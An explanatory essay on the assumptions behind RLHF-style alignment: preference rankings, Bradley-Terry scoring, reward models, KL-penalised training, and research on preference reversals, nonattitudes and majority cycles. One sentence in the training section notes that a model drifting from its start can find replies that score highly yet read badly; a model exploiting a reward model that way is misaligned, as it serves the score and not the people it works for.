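# Alignment as a prompt distribution and a preference ranking, and whether human preferences fit it

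## What the model assumes: prompts, replies and a ranking

Language models are computer programs that write text. Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of documents, which makes it fluent but not yet useful as an assistant. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a version of Llama 3.1 405B with only this first stage of training received the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It produced the right name, then continued with the governor of Florida, a gambling law and plant breeders' rights. A further stage of training, called alignment, adjusts the model so that people get the replies they want.

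Much of the theory of alignment assumes that prompts (the texts that a model receives) arrive from some source at fixed rates, that people can rank the possible replies to each prompt, and that a well-aligned model writes the replies they rank higher. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have long asked whether human preferences have the form this requires. The question matters in practice because the standard training methods use formulas that assume they do.

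### The formal problem

A model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole reply $y = (y_1, \dots, y_m)$ is therefore a product:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} \pi(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

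In the theory, a model is just this rule $\pi$, which turns each prompt into a probability distribution over replies, and training changes that distribution.

The alignment problem adds two objects, a prompt distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and a preference relation $\succeq_x$. The distribution specifies how often each prompt occurs. The relation specifies which replies to a prompt $x$ are better, where $y \succeq_x y'$ means that $y$ is at least as good a reply as $y'$, and $y \succ_x y'$ means that it is strictly better. Aligning a model means changing $\pi$ so that, on prompts from $\mathcal{D}$, it puts more probability on higher-ranked replies. *Beyond RLHF* (2025), a theoretical paper on learning from human comparisons, starts from a fixed $\mathcal{D}$. The tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) also draws prompts from a distribution,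 and it assumes that the preference relation is complete and transitive. We can call the two objects together an alignment environment. Many papers share this structure, and no single author seems to have introduced it.

Any claim of alignment is relative to a prompt distribution and a preference ranking. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) points out that comparisons of mathematical reasoning and comparisons of safety define different targets, and that a claim about alignment is only as broad as the prompts and pairs behind it. A model might do very well on bank customers' questions and badly on questions about medicines.

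The problem as stated contains no reward or score, and *Beyond RLHF* uses this point to criticise the usual methods. A ranking identifies the best reply to each prompt, but not how to spread probability over the rest. Read literally, it favours a model that gives the same top reply every time, which is not really what people want when they ask for a poem. *Beyond RLHF* deals with this by assuming that an ideal model exists and that people tend to prefer the replies it would give more often, so that comparisons carry information about its whole distribution. Most other work turns the ranking into a score and then penalises the model for moving far from where it started.

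### Seven assumptions

The assumptions below are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest. The third through sixth do not imply one another. The seventh implies the first two, at least for the pattern of choices over many trials.

1. People have a verdict on every pair of replies: one is better, or the two are equally good. Someone comparing a funny eulogy with a solemn one may find neither better and still refuse to call them equal.
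2. Verdicts are transitive, so that A over B and B over C always bring A over C. A reader may prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its brevity, and C to A for its kindness.
3. Each prompt stands alone, and the verdict on two replies to it does not depend on how the model replies to other prompts. One joke may be the best reply to each of a thousand requests for a joke, and yet nobody wants a model that tells only that joke.
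4. One relation stands for many people. A lawyer may prefer the exact explanation of a lease and a first-time tenant the simple one.
5. The relation stays the same over time. A user who enjoys chatty replies in the first week may be sick of them by the tenth.
6. Neither the prompts nor the preferences depend on the model in training. Once a model becomes good at programming, people send it more programming questions.
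7. The chance that a person picks one reply over another follows the Bradley-Terry model, a formula set out below. Someone who picks A over B nine times in ten, and B over C nine times in ten, would then have to pick A over C almost 99 times in 100, and might do so only 95 times.

Completeness is easy to overlook because the usual way of collecting data guarantees it. A preference dataset for language models typically records a winner and a loser for each pair, so an annotator (the person who compares the replies) must pick a winner even when they have no view. Many people decline to choose when they are allowed to. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) uses a survey in which 303 students in Vienna compared six European universities, two at a time, as places to spend a semester abroad. Sixty-seven of them expressed no preference between Milan and Barcelona. That answer could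 come from a student who found the two equally attractive or from one who had no opinion, and the form did not distinguish these cases. Statisticians often credit half of such answers to each side, or add an extra parameter for near-ties. Both methods in effect treat "no preference" as "about equal".

Some papers narrow the assumption that one preference relation stands for many people until it claims very little. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) uses "true human preference" to mean whatever preference an annotator's data define, not one shared by all humans. This keeps the mathematics sound but leaves open whose preferences the model ends up with. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat differences between users and user-specific aims as reasons a learned score can fail on new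 prompts and replies. More data of the same kind may not help. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey by Raheja and Pochhi (2026), reports a result by Qin and colleagues that comparing two replies at a time cannot reveal hidden types of annotator, and that annotators must rank three or more replies together to reveal them. Pooling can also produce a majority cycle even when every individual's ranking is consistent.

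*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) counts preference change among the field's known difficulties. It objects more broadly to treating preferences as basic, an approach it calls preferentist.

### From a ranking to a score

Completeness and transitivity matter because together they allow numbers to replace the relation. A score $r(x, y)$ represents the relation if $r(x, y) \ge r(x, y')$ exactly when $y \succeq_x y'$.

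Such a score always exists when there are finitely many replies. Let each reply's score be the number of replies it is at least as good as, including itself. If $y$ is strictly better than $y'$, then by transitivity $y$ is at least as good as every reply that $y'$ is at least as good as. Reply $y$ is also at least as good as itself, but $y'$ is not at least as good as $y$, so $y$ has the higher score. If $y$ and $y'$ are equally good, transitivity gives them the same score. Completeness ensures that there are no other cases.

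A cycle makes this impossible under any scoring. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the scores would have to satisfy $r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A)$, and no number is greater than itself. An incomplete relation fails for a different reason: any two numbers stand in some order or are equal, so a score supplies a verdict where people gave none. (Infinite sets of options need further conditions. They do not arise here, since a finite vocabulary and a limit on length leave a finite, if astronomical, number of replies.)

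The resulting score shows only the order of the replies. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 give the same ranking as scores of 100, 2 and 1, so a ranking doesn't show how strong a preference is, which is one of the objections to using it as a target. The score also has no zero point to separate good replies from bad ones. Cattelan observes that two people can give identical comparisons even if one likes every item and the other dislikes them all. An annotator who picks the better of two terrible replies therefore leaves the same record as one who picks the better of two excellent replies.

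### From a score to choice probabilities

In practice, different annotators choose differently between the same two replies, and the same annotator sometimes chooses differently on different days. Learning scores from such data requires a rule that relates the replies' scores to how often annotators choose each one.

Random utility models supply it by adding an error. When a person compares replies A and B, the values they act on are $r(A) + \epsilon_A$ and $r(B) + \epsilon_B$, and they choose whichever is larger. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right), the probability of choosing A works out as

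$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo's 1928 work on rating chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Normally distributed errors give the Thurstone model, which usually fits about equally well in practice.

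The odds of choosing A over B are $P(A \succ B)/P(B \succ A)$. Rearranging the formula gives the logarithm of these odds as the difference in scores, $r(A) - r(B)$. The score difference between A and C is the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C, so the log-odds add in the same way. The odds of choosing A over C are therefore the odds of choosing A over B multiplied by the odds of choosing B over C.

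If replies A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, then A leads B by 1, and the odds that people choose A over B are $e^1 \approx 2.72$ to 1, a probability of 0.73. B also leads C by 1, so people choose B over C with the same probability. A leads C by 2, so the odds are $e^2 \approx 7.39$ to 1, the product of the two earlier odds, and the probability is 0.88. Under this model, the first two probabilities determine the third.

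The same constraint has another form, the product rule:

$$P(A \succ B)\,P(B \succ C)\,P(C \succ A) = P(A \succ C)\,P(C \succ B)\,P(B \succ A)$$

The two sides describe cycles in opposite directions, and the rule makes them equally likely. In the example, each has a probability of about 0.064. If the three answers are independent, about one round of questions in eight ends in a cycle, even though the underlying scores form a consistent ranking. An occasional cycle is therefore not evidence against the Bradley-Terry model, but a persistent surplus of cycles in one direction would be.

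The formula can be justified on principle as well as for convenience. Hamilton and colleagues present I. J. Good's 1955 derivation, which assumes that odds multiply along a chain of comparisons and uses calculus to show that the log-odds must then be a difference of scores. R. Duncan Luce derived the same formula in 1959 from his choice axiom, under which the relative chances of choosing two options do not depend on what other options are available. Both assumptions are plausible for simple choices, but neither is obvious for replies that differ in several ways at once. Luce himself allowed that complex choices might depend on how people group the options as they decide.

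### Weaker forms of transitivity

Between a bare ranking and the Bradley-Terry model lie three conditions known as stochastic transitivity, which restate transitivity for probabilities. Suppose that people choose A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time. The conditions then differ in how often people must choose A over C:

- weak: $P(A \succ C) \ge 1/2$
- moderate: $P(A \succ C) \ge \min\{P(A \succ B),\, P(B \succ C)\}$
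- strong: $P(A \succ C) \ge \max\{P(A \succ B),\, P(B \succ C)\}$

If the two known probabilities are 0.70 and 0.80, the requirements compare as follows.

| Condition | Probability of choosing A over C |
|---|---|
| Weak | at least 0.50 |
| Moderate | at least 0.70 |
| Strong | at least 0.80 |
| Bradley-Terry | 0.90, neither more nor less |

The strong condition implies the moderate one, which implies the weak one. Bradley-Terry and Thurstone satisfy the strong condition, as does any model in which the chance of a choice rises with the difference between two scores, because when A scores at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, the gap from A to C is at least as large as the gap from A to B or from B to C. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) notes that weak stochastic transitivity is transitivity of the underlying preference relation, where "A is at least as good as B" means that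 people choose A at least half the time.

Data that violate the strong condition are evidence against Bradley-Terry, but the replies can still be ranked as long as the weak condition holds.

One reason to assume Bradley-Terry, even though something weaker would preserve the ranking, is statistical. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves that, under the strong condition, the error in the estimated probabilities can shrink roughly in proportion to $1/n$ as the number of items $n$ grows. It also proves that the moderate and weak conditions are too permissive for meaningful estimation, because comparisons already made provide too little information about the others. A developer who wants to learn from a limited number of comparisons has to assume more than transitivity, whether or not people's choices justify it.

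### Where the assumptions enter training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turned this picture into working systems. Lambert treats the recipe for InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, as the standard form. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. For mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, developers also train models directly on correctness, without using human preferences. RLHF and related methods remain the main tool for qualities that no program can check.

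Developers start with a model they have already trained on example answers, here $\pi_0$. They then draw prompts from a collection that represents the tasks they care about. This collection serves as $\mathcal{D}$, which the procedure assumes is a fixed prompt distribution.

*Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (2024) describes the typical arrangement, in which the starting model writes two replies to each prompt and an annotator picks the better one. This forced choice builds in completeness, the assumption that any two replies to a prompt can be ranked. Annotators also see one prompt at a time and compare only replies to that prompt, which builds in the assumption that each prompt stands alone. Comparing only replies to the same prompt is more a habit than a necessity. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), Sun, Shen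 and Ton found no inherent advantage in it, and they consider comparing replies to different prompts as an alternative.

Next comes the reward model, a learned function $\hat r(x, y)$ that gives every reply a single number. It is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs a score instead of a word. Training fits it by maximum likelihood, which means finding the scores under which the annotators' actual choices were most probable. For a pair in which the annotator chose $y_w$ over $y_l$, the quantity to minimise is

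$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat r(x, y_w) - \hat r(x, y_l))}}$$

which is the negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability. Transitivity enters here along with the Bradley-Terry model, since single numbers cannot represent a cycle. A researcher who wished to avoid both could begin, as *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) does, from a general function that takes two replies and returns the probability of preferring one to the other. There are ways of training on such comparisons without a reward.

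This step also treats disagreement between people as noise. Sun and colleagues list the assumptions under which the formula describes a crowd of annotators. Every reply has a fixed true score. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each reply's score and picks the reply with the higher total, with no further element of chance. The differences between these biases follow a logistic distribution, which is the same for every prompt and pair of replies. Under these assumptions, the randomness comes entirely from which annotator gets the question. The lawyer and the tenant want different explanations of a lease, but the model treats their choices as noisy measurements of the same underlying quality.

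Typical preference datasets contain too few comparisons per reply to test transitivity directly. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where some 1.7 million comparisons covered 130 language models, and each model appeared in more than 26,000 on average. In a typical preference dataset, each reply is compared with exactly one other, so $N$ replies yield $N/2$ comparisons, and the reward model has to estimate the rest from similarities between texts. A cycle would require each reply in it to be compared with at least two others, so such a dataset cannot contain one.

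In the last step, training adjusts the language model to earn high scores from the reward model while staying close to its starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\hat r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

The first term is the average score over prompts from $\mathcal{D}$. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another and is zero when they are identical; $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. It is needed because the reward model is only an approximation, and a model that drifts far enough can find high-scoring replies that read badly. Raheja and Pochhi add that the penalty preserves variety. The problem has an exact solution, in which each reply's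 new probability is proportional to its old one multiplied by $e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}$.

Suppose that the replies with scores 2, 1 and 0 are the only three possible and start out equally likely. With $\beta = 1$, their probabilities become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Halving $\beta$ gives 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, the top reply's probability approaches 1. The size of the gaps between scores now matters, although the ranking doesn't include it. Scores of 100, 2 and 1 would give the same ranking but put practically all the probability on the first reply, even with $\beta = 1$. The gaps come from the Bradley-Terry fit, which treats a lopsided split among annotators as a large difference in quality. Sun and colleagues argue correctly that picking the best reply requires only the right order of scores, but training with this penalty also depends on the gaps. Direct preference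 optimisation, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model by inverting the exact solution and fitting the language model directly to the comparisons. It keeps the Bradley-Terry formula, so it depends on the gaps in the same way.

This last step also assumes stability and independence from the model. The annotators judged replies from $\pi_0$ at one time, on prompts collected beforehand. Training then treats their judgments as valid for a different model's replies, given later to other people, in answer to whatever they ask.

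## Two explanations of inconsistent answers: random error, or no settled preference

An annotator who compares the same two replies a month apart may pick A the first time and B the second. The Bradley-Terry formula treats this inconsistency as random error around a fixed ranking. Many psychologists and political scientists would say instead that the annotator had no settled preference on either day and formed one each time from whatever the question brought to mind. The explanation affects whether a developer should buy more labels, because more labels average out random error but don't create a settled preference where there was none.

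### Random error around a ranking

Thurstone set out the random-error view in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* in 1927. He wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting or children's drawings. Observers who compare the same two specimens repeatedly do not always give the same answer. Thurstone supposed that each specimen makes an impression that varies from one occasion to the next around a most common value, and that the observer picks whichever specimen makes the stronger impression at that moment. The most common value is the specimen's place on the scale. The amount of variation is a separate property, and it is large for an ambiguous specimen.

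On this account, inconsistency is useful. An observer who never wavered would reveal only the order of the specimens, whereas the proportion of times that a wavering observer picks A shows how far A stands above B:

$$S_A - S_B = x_{AB}\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}$$

Here $S_A$ and $S_B$ are the positions of A and B on the scale, $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ measure the size of their fluctuations, and $\rho$ is the correlation between those fluctuations. $x_{AB}$ is the proportion of times the observer picks A over B, converted into standard deviations of a normal curve. In the simplest case, where the fluctuations are equally large and uncorrelated, the right-hand side becomes $1.41\,x_{AB}$ in units of $\sigma$. An observer who picks A over B 75% of the time has $x_{AB} = 0.67$, which puts A about 0.95 units above B. If B is equally far above C, the observer should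 pick A over C 91% of the time.

The correlation allows for the effect of mood. Someone in a generous mood sees more merit in both specimens, and the two changes partly cancel when the person compares them. When the person rates a single specimen, there is no second change to offset the first.

Luce's model, which leads to the Bradley-Terry formula, gives almost the same prediction. Odds multiply along a chain of comparisons, so the same observer should pick A over C with odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. Sun and colleagues note that the formula follows whether the randomness is in the annotator's valuation or in the comparison itself, so a good fit doesn't show where the inconsistency comes from.

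People's choices do often waver in the way these models predict. In a 1951 experiment described in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (Loomes and Pogrebna, 2017), Mosteller and Nogee offered people a one-third chance of losing 5 cents and a two-thirds chance of winning a prize that varied in size. They repeated each offer up to 14 times over several weeks. One participant always refused when the prize was 5 or 7 cents and always accepted when it was 16. For prizes in between, the acceptance rate rose with the prize from 7% to 93%. Other participants were often less orderly but showed the same kind of variability. A person with no preference about the gamble would have had no reason to accept it more often as the prize rose.

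### When averaging works

In both models, people pick the higher-scoring reply more than half the time. Given enough independent answers, a majority vote will therefore almost always find it. Suppose that each label is right 75% of the time and that errors are independent. A majority of five is right whenever at least three labels are, which happens with probability

$$10(0.75)^3(0.25)^2 + 5(0.75)^4(0.25) + (0.75)^5 \approx 0.90$$

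Now suppose that annotators never slip at random, but a quarter of the questions have wording that leads everyone to the wrong answer. A single label is again right 75% of the time, but collecting more labels doesn't improve accuracy because every annotator gives the same answer to a given question.

| Labels per question | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared errors |
|---|---|---|
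| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 90% | 75% |
| 9 | 95% | 75% |
| 25 | 99.7% | 75% |

Annotators who make the same errors also agree with one another perfectly, so a developer who judged quality by agreement would prefer their data. When the bias is milder, combining several people's labels can produce more errors than using one person's. If a misleading question independently fools each person with probability 75%, a majority of five gets it wrong about 90% of the time.

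Defenders of the random-error view need not stop at majority votes. Since Dawid and Skene's work in 1979, statisticians have estimated how reliable each annotator is along with the answers themselves. In a Bradley-Terry model this can take the form of one extra number per annotator:

$$P_a(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\kappa_a (r(A) - r(B))}}$$

A careful annotator has a large $\kappa_a$, and a person who guesses has a $\kappa_a$ of zero and no influence on the scores. Weighting annotators by reliability can help considerably. If their errors are independent, the best weight for a vote is the logarithm of the voter's odds of being right, which is 2.2 for someone right 90% of the time and 0.41 for someone right 60% of the time, so one careful annotator outvotes five mediocre ones. A further term can give a bonus to whichever reply appears first. A developer who shuffles the order can estimate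 this bonus from the data and keep it out of the fitted scores.

Thurstone was more cautious about pooling many people's judgments than about using one person's. He thought pooling judgments of handwriting was safe if the group was not split by prejudices for or against particular elements of a specimen. Annotators who either love or loathe bullet points would violate that condition. The theory also did not originally treat the minority answer as a mistake. *Three Psychophysical Laws*, which discusses the same law, points out that such judgments have no objective standard of correctness, and that the proportions count similar judgments rather than correct ones. Calling a label "right 75% of the time" assumes an underlying ranking, and the comparisons alone cannot establish that one exists.

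### Preferences that people construct on the spot

The best-known evidence against a single underlying ranking comes from gambles. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave 173 students pairs of bets with about the same average payoff. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell each one for.

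People who value one bet more should choose it and also price it higher. But 127 of the students priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal was rare, and 144 students never made it. Indifference does not explain the pattern, because students reported equally strong preferences whether they reversed or were consistent.

Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether random error could explain it. Let $p$ be the probability that a student truly prefers the safe bet, and let $r$ and $s$ be the probabilities of misreporting that preference when choosing and when pricing. The two kinds of reversal then have these probabilities:

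- choosing the safe bet but pricing the long shot higher: $p(1-r)s + (1-p)r(1-s)$
- choosing the long shot but pricing the safe bet higher: $pr(1-s) + (1-p)(1-r)s$

For random error to explain the students' answers, $p(1-p)$ would have to equal 0.295, but it cannot exceed 0.25. It comes closest at $p = 0.5$, where the two kinds of reversal should be equally common whatever the error rates, but they made up 42.5% and 3.1% of the answers.

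This rules out only a simple error model, and Loomes and Pogrebna show how a subtler one could produce a lopsided pattern. If 100 people value both bets equally on average but waver more about the long shot, they might choose the long shot over a sum of money somewhat above that value 27% of the time, but the safe bet over the same sum only 7% of the time, while splitting evenly between the two bets. By chance alone, 12 or 13 of them would then choose the long shot over the money, the money over the safe bet, and the safe bet over the long shot. Only two or three would make the opposite set of choices. The difference would be statistically significant, even though each person's underlying ranking is consistent.

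To separate wavering from a real change of preference, Loomes and Pogrebna had 184 people choose between two bets eight times. The safe bet offered an 80% chance of £12, and the long shot a 25% chance of £50. Participants also chose between each bet and various sums of money, four times per sum. Their choices imply that a bet's value is the sum at which they would take the bet half the time. Each participant also stated a value for each bet directly, four times.

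| | Safe bet | Long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Average value implied by repeated choices | £8.18 | £6.55 |
| Average value stated directly | £8.87 | £18.32 |

When Loomes and Pogrebna inferred values from choices, only 13 people reversed their preferences, 12 of them in the usual direction. When the same people stated values, 117 reversed in the usual direction and one in the other. Eighty-five of them chose the safe bet all eight times but valued the long shot at more than £12, the most the safe bet could pay.

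Noise in pricing alone does not explain why people's prices disagreed with their choices. People who put a high price on one long shot also tended to put a high price on another, with a rank correlation of 0.92. But the value a person stated for a long shot had a correlation of only 0.17 with the value implied by that person's choices. An interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic records similarly steady answers from one student in the original experiments. The student chose the safe bet all three times, priced it at 400 points each time, and priced the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. When asked, the student said they were satisfied with both the bids and the choices.

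Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that the two tasks call for different thinking. Someone naming a price starts from the amount to win and adjusts downwards, usually not far enough for a long shot. Someone choosing between bets has no such starting point and can compare the chances of winning directly. One participant said a bet's worth changed when it was on its own because there was nothing to compare it with.

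Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) draws on two decades of attempts to eliminate preference reversals. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott had designed experiments to address thirteen possible objections, including that people behave oddly for psychologists, but the reversals persisted. Slovic concludes that when options are important, complex or unfamiliar, people construct their preferences as they answer rather than reading them off a "master list". Reversals also occur outside gambling. In one study that Slovic reports, 41% of participants chose cleaner air over a better computer but put the higher price on the computer. Other experimenters eventually eliminated reversals among bets by using markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, which shows that people can learn to be consistent. But this gives little reason to expect consistency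 from annotators, who lose no money by contradicting an earlier answer.

Developers could reply that they ask people for choices, not prices. In *Lecture 8*, part of a course on RLHF, Lambert observes that almost everyone trains on comparisons and keeps ratings as supplementary data. When people repeated the same choices, Loomes and Pogrebna found mostly random variation around a stable ranking, which favours the random-error view. But their bets differed only in prize and probability, whereas two replies about a bereavement differ in tone, length, accuracy and tact, and a small change in the instructions can direct attention to any of these. Loomes and Pogrebna also decline to say that choices show the true preference and prices distort it.

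### Answers without an opinion

A constructed preference at least reflects something the person cares about, but some answers may not. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981) reviews a debate that political scientist Philip Converse started in 1964. Converse used a survey that asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Individual answers changed a great deal, but the overall split of opinion barely changed. Answers four years apart also matched about as well as answers two years apart. If people had been gradually changing their minds, their answers should have differed more over the longer gap.

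Converse proposed that respondents fell into two groups, one with fixed opinions and one that answered at random. If so, anyone who switched sides between the first two surveys must belong to the random group, and their second answer should not help to predict their third. The model fitted almost perfectly on a question about the government's role in housing and electric power. It fitted the other questions less well, which Converse attributed to a small number of people who really had changed their minds.

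Critics who reanalysed the data took essentially the random-error view and attributed the error to vague questions. Pierce and Rose argued in 1974 that attitudes were stable and only the responses varied, and Christopher Achen reached a similar conclusion a year later. Smith thinks both sides oversimplify, since there is a continuum between a firm opinion and none. Still, several findings suggest that people often answer without an opinion. When a 1978 survey explicitly offered "don't know" on a question about being liberal or conservative, the share choosing it rose from 4.7% to 22.4%. In an earlier study, between 14% and 47% of people who could not define a term in a question still gave an opinion on it. The usual annotation form requires a winner, so it would record all of these people as having a preference.

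### Four kinds of annotation

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply this research to RLHF in *Position*. They argue that developers should ask whether annotations are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them, and they sort annotations into four categories. The examples below come from people who rated the same reply more than once on a scale up to 100.

| Category | Example | Proposed test | Proposed treatment |
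|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no preference behind the answer | A routine greeting, rated 10, 50 and 100 | Ask the same question in a later session | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference: a view assembled on the spot | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 | Ask again in different words with the same meaning | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
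| Measurement artifact: a failure of the task | A reply that merely repeated the prompt, rated 47 and 1 | Reverse the order of the replies, and look for ratings that make no sense | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference: a real view, perhaps still forming | A reply agreeing that a good person can't lead an insurrection, rated 63 and 85 | Check that answers survive the other tests and fit the person's answers to related questions | Train on it |

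These tests all measure inconsistency, so they miss annotators who interpret a criterion differently but apply their own interpretations consistently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third easy to act on. Each could repeat their own answers exactly and pass every test, but the pooled data would mix three different qualities. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators about how they understand the criteria, or testing statistically whether an item works differently for different groups. Annotators who read a word differently need a clearer question, rather than the different models that people with different values may need.

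The categories are easier to define than to detect. Every example in the table came from repeat ratings of identical material, so the proposed rewording test did not identify the constructed preference. Coders instead judged the content. They called an inconsistency a non-attitude if the reply gave no plausible basis for a preference, and a constructed preference if the reply could reasonably look good from one angle and bad from another. This is sensible, but the label then depends partly on the coders' view of what annotators ought to care about.

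Repeating a question also does not distinguish a non-attitude from a tie. Someone who considers two replies equally good and someone who has no view will both choose at random and give the same answer twice about half the time. Even someone with a clear preference, who picks A 75% of the time, will give different answers on two occasions with probability $2 \times 0.75 \times 0.25$, or 37.5%. One way to tell a tie from a non-attitude is to improve one of the replies. A person who found them equal should now favour the better one, while a person with no view should keep guessing.

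### Replies and answers

Ghafouri and colleagues accept part of the random-error view. They agree that an annotator who picks A in 75% of contexts, because different legitimate considerations come to mind, has a weak preference, and that a developer can reasonably train on it. But they object to treating every contradiction as a weak preference.

The most serious objection is that a richer error model could handle the rest, with extra terms for unreliable annotators, odd questions and the position of a reply. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that the four categories need different treatment, which more parameters would not provide. This argument goes too far for non-attitudes, since giving an annotator a reliability of zero amounts to excluding them. It is more convincing for the effects of wording. If 80% of annotators choose A over B under one set of instructions, the cause could be a large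 difference in quality, or a small difference plus the influence of the instructions. No model can separate these explanations without answers collected under differently worded instructions.

Their other answer is that the inconsistency tends in one direction. In their data, annotators who were less consistent about harm also tended to rate prompts as less harmful, whereas ordinary noise models assume errors in both directions. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the scale stops at 100. An error can only lower the rating of a prompt that deserves 100, so even random mistakes would make careless raters seem lenient about very harmful prompts. Loomes and Pogrebna describe a similar proposal by MacCrimmon and Smith about gambles, that a long shot leaves more room for an overestimate than a safe bet does.

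Ghafouri and colleagues say that inconsistencies persisted among annotators who passed attention checks and gave steady answers on unambiguous items, which counts against inattention as the explanation. Lichtenstein and Slovic's gambling experiments support them. In the third experiment, 14 students played for real money, made every decision three times and heard their earlier answers before the last round. Six still reversed their preferences at every opportunity, and five more did so sometimes. But passing an attention check does not mean a person reads every reply. One annotator rated an accurate explanation of whether people may bury a geocache (a hidden container in a treasure-hunting game) at 89 once and 15 another time. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude, although a misreading or a slip of the mouse would explain it just as well.

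Their examples are also ratings. Thurstone's model gives a reason to expect comparisons to be steadier than ratings, because a passing mood affects both of the replies being compared. Inconsistent ratings may overstate how inconsistent comparisons are, and developers mostly train on comparisons.

Independent errors average out over thousands of labels, but averaging can entrench errors that are not independent. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how common the harmful kinds of error are, or whether removing them would produce a better reward model.

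### Where the predictions differ

The two explanations differ on whether annotators' errors are independent. If contradictions are random, one annotator's mistake should not make another's more likely, after accounting for how close the replies are in quality. Planting pairs in which one reply contains a known factual mistake would test this better than measuring agreement between annotators, because a shared error also shifts the majority answer. Random errors would be scattered across the planted pairs, but a misleading cue, such as a confident tone, would make many annotators miss the same mistakes.

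The two explanations also differ on whether errors favour one option. Symmetric error in a noisier procedure can bring a lopsided vote closer to an even split, but it cannot reverse the majority. In Loomes and Pogrebna's experiment, participants picked the safe bet in 80% of direct choices, yet 85% of them put a higher value on the long shot. Symmetric error cannot explain that reversal, but a procedure that draws attention to the prize can.

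Finally, the two explanations differ on whether rewording a question changes the answers. Rewording should be compared with an exact repeat of the question, because people contradict themselves even then. Someone who picks A 75% of the time will contradict an earlier answer 37.5% of the time on an exact repeat, and just as often on a reworded question if the wording has no effect. If the new wording lowers the chance of picking A to 40%, contradictions rise to 55%, and most answers to the new wording favour B.

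## Comparisons without a ranking: majority cycles and training as a game

The dispute over random error is about individual annotators, but pooling their answers raises a separate problem. Even if every annotator had a settled, transitive ranking, their combined answers might not fit any ranking. Some researchers therefore give up the single ranking and train a model to write replies that win pairwise comparisons, rather than replies that earn a high score.

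### How consistent people produce a cycle

Suppose a lawyer, a landlord and a first-time tenant read three explanations of a lease. A is the most precise, B is the shortest and C is the friendliest.

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | A | B | C |
| Landlord | B | C | A |
| Tenant | C | A | B |

Each person's ranking is transitive, but the majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle. The lawyer and the tenant prefer A to B, the lawyer and the landlord prefer B to C, and the landlord and the tenant prefer C to A, so each preference has a two-thirds majority. A larger survey will find the same majorities if lawyers, landlords and tenants each make up a third of the population.

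A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these comparisons gives all three replies the same score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain why. With unlimited data and a free choice of score for each reply, the best fit makes every reply's predicted number of wins match its actual number. If annotators compare all pairs equally often, this means that for each reply $y$

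$$\sum_{z \neq y} P(y \succ z) = \sum_{z \neq y} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(z))}}$$

Each of the three explanations of the lease wins two-thirds of its comparisons with one rival and a third of those with the other, which averages to a half. Equal scores match that average, but they predict an even split on every pair, when the real split is always two to one. Training on equal scores leaves the relative probabilities of the three replies unchanged.

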